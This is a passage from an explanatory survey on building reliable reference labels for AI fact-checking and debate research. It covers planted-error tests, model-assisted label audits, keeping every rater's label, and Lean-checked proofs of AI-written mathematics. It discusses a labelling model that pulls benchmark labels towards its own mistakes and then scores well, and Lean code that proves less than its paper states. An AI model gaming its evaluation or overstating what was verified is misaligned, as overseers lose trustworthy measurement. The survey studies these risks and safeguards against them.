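Raters can check the first two against evidence, and a debate might correct anyone who is wrong about them. Raters can't settle the third by consulting a document, so everyone could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the original claim.

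Some ambiguous claims become clear when they are split into more specific ones. "The legal drinking age is 18" can become one claim about Britain and another about the United States, and each has a definite answer. But neither answer shows which country the original speaker meant, and if the judge has to call the original claim "true" or "false", the verdict still depends on that country. Carro and colleagues tried to keep such cases out of their debates by requiring each debater to defend a consistent general position, so that the two could not end up saying the same thing in different words.

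When a debate is about an ambiguous claim, the most accurate result may be a statement of what each side means by the disputed word. A judge who can only name a winner cannot report this result.

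## Better reference labels: revision, planted errors and formal proof

Every experiment on debate and critique used an answer key, and the results are only as reliable as that key. When one person's verdict is too unreliable to serve as the key, researchers can plant claims whose answers they already know, let models challenge the recorded labels, or keep every rater's verdict instead of choosing one. In mathematics, they can also have software check the reasoning.

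### Claims with known answers

Huang and colleagues needed to label claims in AI-written research reports for their study, *DeepFact*. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult one can take a specialist hours to check. Adding a second specialist did not help much in their pilot, because people from even a slightly different field often deferred to the first. Such deference raises agreement without making the labels more accurate.

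To measure accuracy directly, they recruited PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory, who wrote research questions on subjects they had published on. Each student chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about checking and judged about 40 claims from each. The pay averaged $30 an hour, and the students knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

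The hidden tests were 143 planted claims. The researchers made 120 of them false by editing real sentences from the reports. One edit swapped the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance. Another changed a rate of one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third called persistence the primary factor behind language learners' listening scores, although the cited study had found only that it was one of the factors. The other 23 claims were narrow statements that their cited sources clearly supported.

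Planting an error is much easier than verifying an ordinary claim, because the researcher only has to confirm that the edit made the sentence wrong. This still takes some care, since editing a sentence that was already wrong could accidentally correct it. After the study, the students learned how the researchers had made the planted claims and agreed with the intended answer for all but one.

Working alone, the students judged 87 of the 143 planted claims correctly (60.8 percent). Someone who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84 percent, because that share of the planted claims was false.

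The students' accuracy on the other claims may have been higher than 60.8 percent, because only about 27 percent of those claims were unsupported, compared with 84 percent of the planted ones. A student who accepted every supported claim and caught 64 of the 120 planted errors would score 60.8 percent on the planted claims. The same student would label about 87 percent of the other claims correctly, if natural errors are as hard to spot as planted ones. Still, the students must have missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors, even though they were working in their own fields and had money at stake.

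### Letting models challenge the labels

Huang and colleagues then let models dispute the students' labels, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. A model judges every claim in the benchmark.
2. Where its verdict differs from the label, it has to submit its reasoning and evidence.
3. An auditor compares this with the reasoning behind the existing label, and changes the label if the model's case is stronger.
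4. The researchers score the model against the revised labels.

The students acted as auditors for three rounds, each with a stronger model. They did not know how good each model was, and the researchers warned them that both the models' verdicts and their own could be wrong. Accuracy on the planted claims rose to 80.4 percent after the first round, about 86 percent after the second and 90.9 percent after the third.

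In the first round, the students and the model corrected each other as follows:

| Student alone | Model | Student after the audit | Share of planted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

The model alone was right on about 73 percent of these claims, so the audited labels were better than either the students' or the model's. When exactly one of the two was right, the students ended up with the right answer on 51 of 63 claims (81 percent). In the oversight experiments, by contrast, people often did no better than if they had accepted the model's answer. The students may have done better because they were specialists and had already researched each claim.

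The student and the model were both wrong on 11.2 percent of the claims, and the audit corrected none of these errors. Only a disagreement between them triggers an audit, so an error they both make remains until a better model disputes it.

Every student went through the same sequence of rounds, so part of the improvement may come from looking at difficult claims again. A comparison group that took a second look without a model's help would show how much. Auditing more disputes improved accuracy. In a simulation that used only a random quarter of the audits in each round, accuracy reached 76.2 percent after three rounds, compared with 85.3 percent with half of the audits and 90.9 percent with all of them.

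The full benchmark has 944 claims and took more than 400 hours of expert time, or about 25 minutes per claim. Most of that time went into the original labels. In the test portion, experts worked on 621 claims at the start, then 361, 247 and 182 in the three audit rounds. Together, the audits increased expert time on this portion by about half. That is a modest addition for a developer already paying experts to label claims this difficult, and it catches most of the errors they miss.

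### When models help to write the answer key

All the planted claims had clear answers, so the rise to 90.9 percent is little evidence of how well the audit handles ambiguous claims. Suppose a sentence has two reasonable readings and the students recorded the verdict that fits one of them. A model that argues well for the other reading might get the label changed in the audit without making it any more correct. About a month after the last round, the students reviewed ordinary claims again with all the models' arguments in view, and gave the same verdict 92.7 percent of the time. Their views were therefore stable, but the same arguments could have persuaded them of the same mistake twice.

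*Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, Amazon Science's account of the project for general readers, concludes that ground truth has to become a process. But this process changes only the reference labels, because a claim's correct verdict doesn't depend on how well a model argues.

A model that helps revise the labels may pull them towards its own mistakes, and then score well for repeating them. This risk applies here because Huang and colleagues' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, proposed the changes in the second and third rounds. It reads the whole report for context, searches for documents, queries each one in detail, and searches again if it doesn't have enough evidence. DeepFact-Eval agreed with the final labels 83.4 percent of the time on GPT-4.1, at $1.16 per claim, and 87.2 percent on GPT-5. The best rival scored 69.1 percent. Four older fact-checking tools scored between 52.5 and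 58.5 percent, slightly worse than calling every claim supported.

Some of the evidence suggests that DeepFact-Eval's lead is genuine. Its rival SmolAgents had proposed the changes in the first round, yet it scored 68.8 percent, no better than a rival that had proposed none. No rival beat DeepFact-Eval on the planted claims either, and the correct answers for those claims did not depend on anyone's arguments.

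Huang and colleagues plan several safeguards for future versions:

- Planted claims stay hidden in the benchmark, so a fall in accuracy on them would reveal that revisions are making the labels worse.
- A new model can trigger an audit only if it beats the current labels on the planted claims.
- Experts re-audit the benchmark once revisions have changed more than 5 percent of its verdicts, or about 47 of the 944.
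- Each version has a number and a list of changes, and researchers have to say which version they used.

The planted claims are good for detecting mistakes that resemble them. They would not detect a gradual shift in how strictly the benchmark treats doubtful sentences, since none of the planted claims are doubtful. The expert re-audit could detect such a shift, especially if the experts label a sample without seeing the models' arguments.

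The re-audit matters more because Huang and colleagues expect models to do most of the auditing in future. In their tests, a model that audited another model's verdicts always improved on that model's accuracy. But all three models ran on either GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. Models from one company tend to share mistakes, so an auditor from another company would be a stronger safeguard.

### Rechecking older benchmarks

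Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on three existing benchmarks and examined the claims on which it disagreed with the label.

| Benchmark | Claims tested | Disagreements | Score on original labels | Estimated accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 188 | 29 | 84.6% | 94.7% |
| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 36 | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| ExpertQA | 200 | 90 | 55.0% | none given |

As in Seo's review, the estimates assume that the checker was right wherever it agreed with the label, so they could only go up.

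SciFact pairs scientific claims with abstracts of research papers. On 12 of the 29 disputed claims, the reviewers found that the abstract did not justify the label. For example, SciFact labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reports no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it mentions a rare variant that other research has tied to a higher risk.

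For the other 17 claims, experts compared the case for the label with the checker's case without knowing which was which. They could not decide on seven, preferred the label on six and preferred the checker on four. Huang and colleagues applied this four-in-ten rate to all 17, which gave the checker about seven more claims, and added the 12 with inadequate abstracts:

(159 + 12 + 7) / 188 = 94.7 percent

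The 12 claims account for most of the increase, but a label can be right even if the evidence attached to it is poor. Counting only the four disputes that the experts decided in the checker's favor gives 163 of 188, or 86.7 percent. The checker's real accuracy on these claims could be anywhere between the two figures, or lower if it shares some of SciFact's mistakes.

The figures for Factcheck-Bench are inconsistent. An estimate of 93.0 percent means the checker was right on 22 of the 36 disputed claims, but the paper's appendix attributes 32 of them to problems with the labels, which would give 98 percent. Some of those 32 have no definite answer, such as the claim that China's Olympic success has been "remarkable" since the 1980s, and shouldn't count for or against the checker.

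The strongest evidence of wrong labels comes from ExpertQA, although Huang and colleagues are more cautious about it because the benchmark doesn't record the reasons for its labels. They used only claims that ExpertQA's own experts had called definitely correct or definitely incorrect. They set aside 14 disputed sentences that made no factual claim, then had new experts label 30 of the remaining 76 without seeing the old label or the checker's verdict. The new experts agreed with the checker on 28 of the 30. But they could use AI tools, so they may have picked up some of the checker's mistakes from a similar model.

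### Keeping every rater's label

A revised label is still a single verdict. For an ambiguous claim, researchers can instead keep all the raters' labels and ask the checker to predict how the raters split. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that this suits modern classifiers because they already give a probability for each label, and reducing the raters' votes to a single label discards the information they need to get those probabilities right. A competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) scored models on how well they predicted the split among raters and, in a separate task, each rater's label.

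One way to score such a prediction is to measure its overlap with the raters' split, by taking the smaller of the checker's probability and the raters' share for each label and adding these up. Suppose ten raters judge whether the king of Cambodia has power, and six say "supported", three say "refuted" and one says "not enough information".

| Checker | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | Overlap |
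|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects disagreement | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Certain it is supported | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Certain it is refuted | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.3 |

The first two checkers would both be right if scored against the majority vote, but the one whose output reflects the dispute gets more credit when scored by overlap.

The overlap score requires several raters for each claim, because with only one, a checker scores best by reporting full confidence in the most likely label. The Brier score avoids this problem.

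A more serious objection is that scoring against raters' opinions rewards a checker for predicting opinion. Suppose a claim is false, but seven raters in ten believe a popular rumor and call it true. A checker that correctly gives "false" a probability of 100 percent has an overlap of 0.3, while one that predicts the 70–30 split scores a perfect 1. The method makes sense if the disagreement is information about the claim, but it does harm if the disagreement is noise. Researchers need to know which kind they have, and they cannot determine this from the split alone.

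*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) objects that scores like this measure a model's agreement with people's opinions, when what matters is whether it makes good decisions. The paper proposes penalizing a wrong decision more when raters nearly all agree and less when they are divided, so that a close call doesn't count as much as an obvious blunder. But this would also penalize a model most for contradicting a mistake that nearly all the raters share.

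### Asking raters which answers they could defend

Raters usually have to choose a single answer, which is part of the problem. Imagine two claims on which raters split 60–40 between "true" and "false". On the first, every rater thinks both answers are defensible and picks one. On the second, 60 percent think only "true" is defensible and 40 percent think only "false" is. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proves that forced choices cannot distinguish these two cases, even if raters make no mistakes. The paper recommends asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, or adding an option to say that more than one answer is reasonable.

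Forced choices can also make a checker look worse than it is. When both answers seem reasonable, people might usually pick "false" and a model "true". They would appear to disagree even though their assessments of the claim match.

Guerdan and colleagues illustrate the effect with online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so nobody knows how many people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers tried several assumptions about this number and compared five models by how often each would agree with the raters on whether to block a comment.

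If none of those people would have accepted "toxic", the usual method of comparing each model with the most common rating picked the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which matched the raters' decisions 61 percent of the time. If 30 percent would have accepted it, the usual method still picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though it matched 55 percent of decisions and Mistral Small matched 84 percent.

More detailed ratings did not guarantee a better choice of model. Under the assumption that nobody would have accepted "toxic", a measure based on squared error chose Mistral Small, which matched only 6 percent of the raters' decisions. Developers therefore need to know what a checker will be used to decide before they choose how to score it. The final version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and reports that forcing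 raters to pick one answer can lead developers to choose a checker that performs up to 31 percent worse than one chosen using ratings in which people marked every reasonable answer.

Fact-checkers could do the same by marking each verdict that a careful colleague might defend. This need not require more ratings, since one rating per item with a suitable extra option was as useful as three without it in Guerdan and colleagues' simulations. But raters who are too generous would make the test easy to pass. If they accepted two of three labels for every claim, a checker that guessed at random would be marked right two thirds of the time.

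### Proofs that software can check

Software can judge each step of a mathematical proof instead of a rater if the proof is formal. In a formal proof, every step follows from the foundations of mathematics by fixed rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that mathematicians use software because these proofs contain far too many steps for people to check by hand. Lean is the most popular of these programs. Someone writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Proofs can build on Lean's main library, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

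Writing formal proofs used to be slow. Hales estimates that the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took 20 years of human work. AI models have made it much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that one of its models had written on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but those three did not, as Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. Formalizing them in Lean would have exposed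 the error, because Lean would have rejected the steps that depended on the wrong sign. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that another 14 proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematical research.

The software can itself be faulty. Lean had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let an invalid proof through. Running the check can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary computer ran out of memory, and the author had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But anyone with such a machine can repeat the check and should get the same answer, whereas a second fact-checker often disagrees with the first.

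### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code. People still have to decide whether that statement is the theorem they care about.

Xena gives an example of how this can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses its "natural numbers", which include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the code as a meaningful statement, but it can't be proved.

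A mistake that makes a theorem too strong is fairly harmless, since the proof will fail, but one that makes it too weak is more dangerous. If the code covered only the much easier case n = 4, Lean would accept a correct proof of that case, and someone who heard only that Lean had checked it might believe the whole theorem was proved.

In OpenAI's release, the Lean code often proves less than the paper. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily be misled.

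Comparing a formal statement with the original is usually much easier than checking a proof. The release includes a major result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for error.

Some statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. To understand the formal statement, a reader would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system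 proved it. This makes sense, because a wrong definition would probably have left the list incomplete, making the statement false and impossible to prove.

Definitions deserve the most care because later proofs depend on them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to formalize known mathematics but warn that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage.

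### Claims that software cannot prove

Formal proof works for claims that follow from definitions and axioms, and for some claims about software, such as that a program always returns a list in the right order. Even for software, though, someone has to write down what the program should do. The customer-service policies in tau2-bench are in ordinary English, and people often disagreed about whether an agent had followed them.

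Most claims that fact-checkers handle are about the world and cannot be derived from axioms. Software can prove that a fall from 1,000 crimes to 600 is a fall of 40 percent, but not that there were 1,000 crimes, because the recorded count depends on whether victims went to the police and whether officers recorded what they heard. It also cannot settle a prediction or a claim that the mayor's policies caused the fall.

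Disputes about words and values are hard to settle by formal proof for a different reason. A program could start from a definition of "power" that includes influence and derive that the king of Cambodia has power, but anyone who thinks power requires legal authority would reject the definition.
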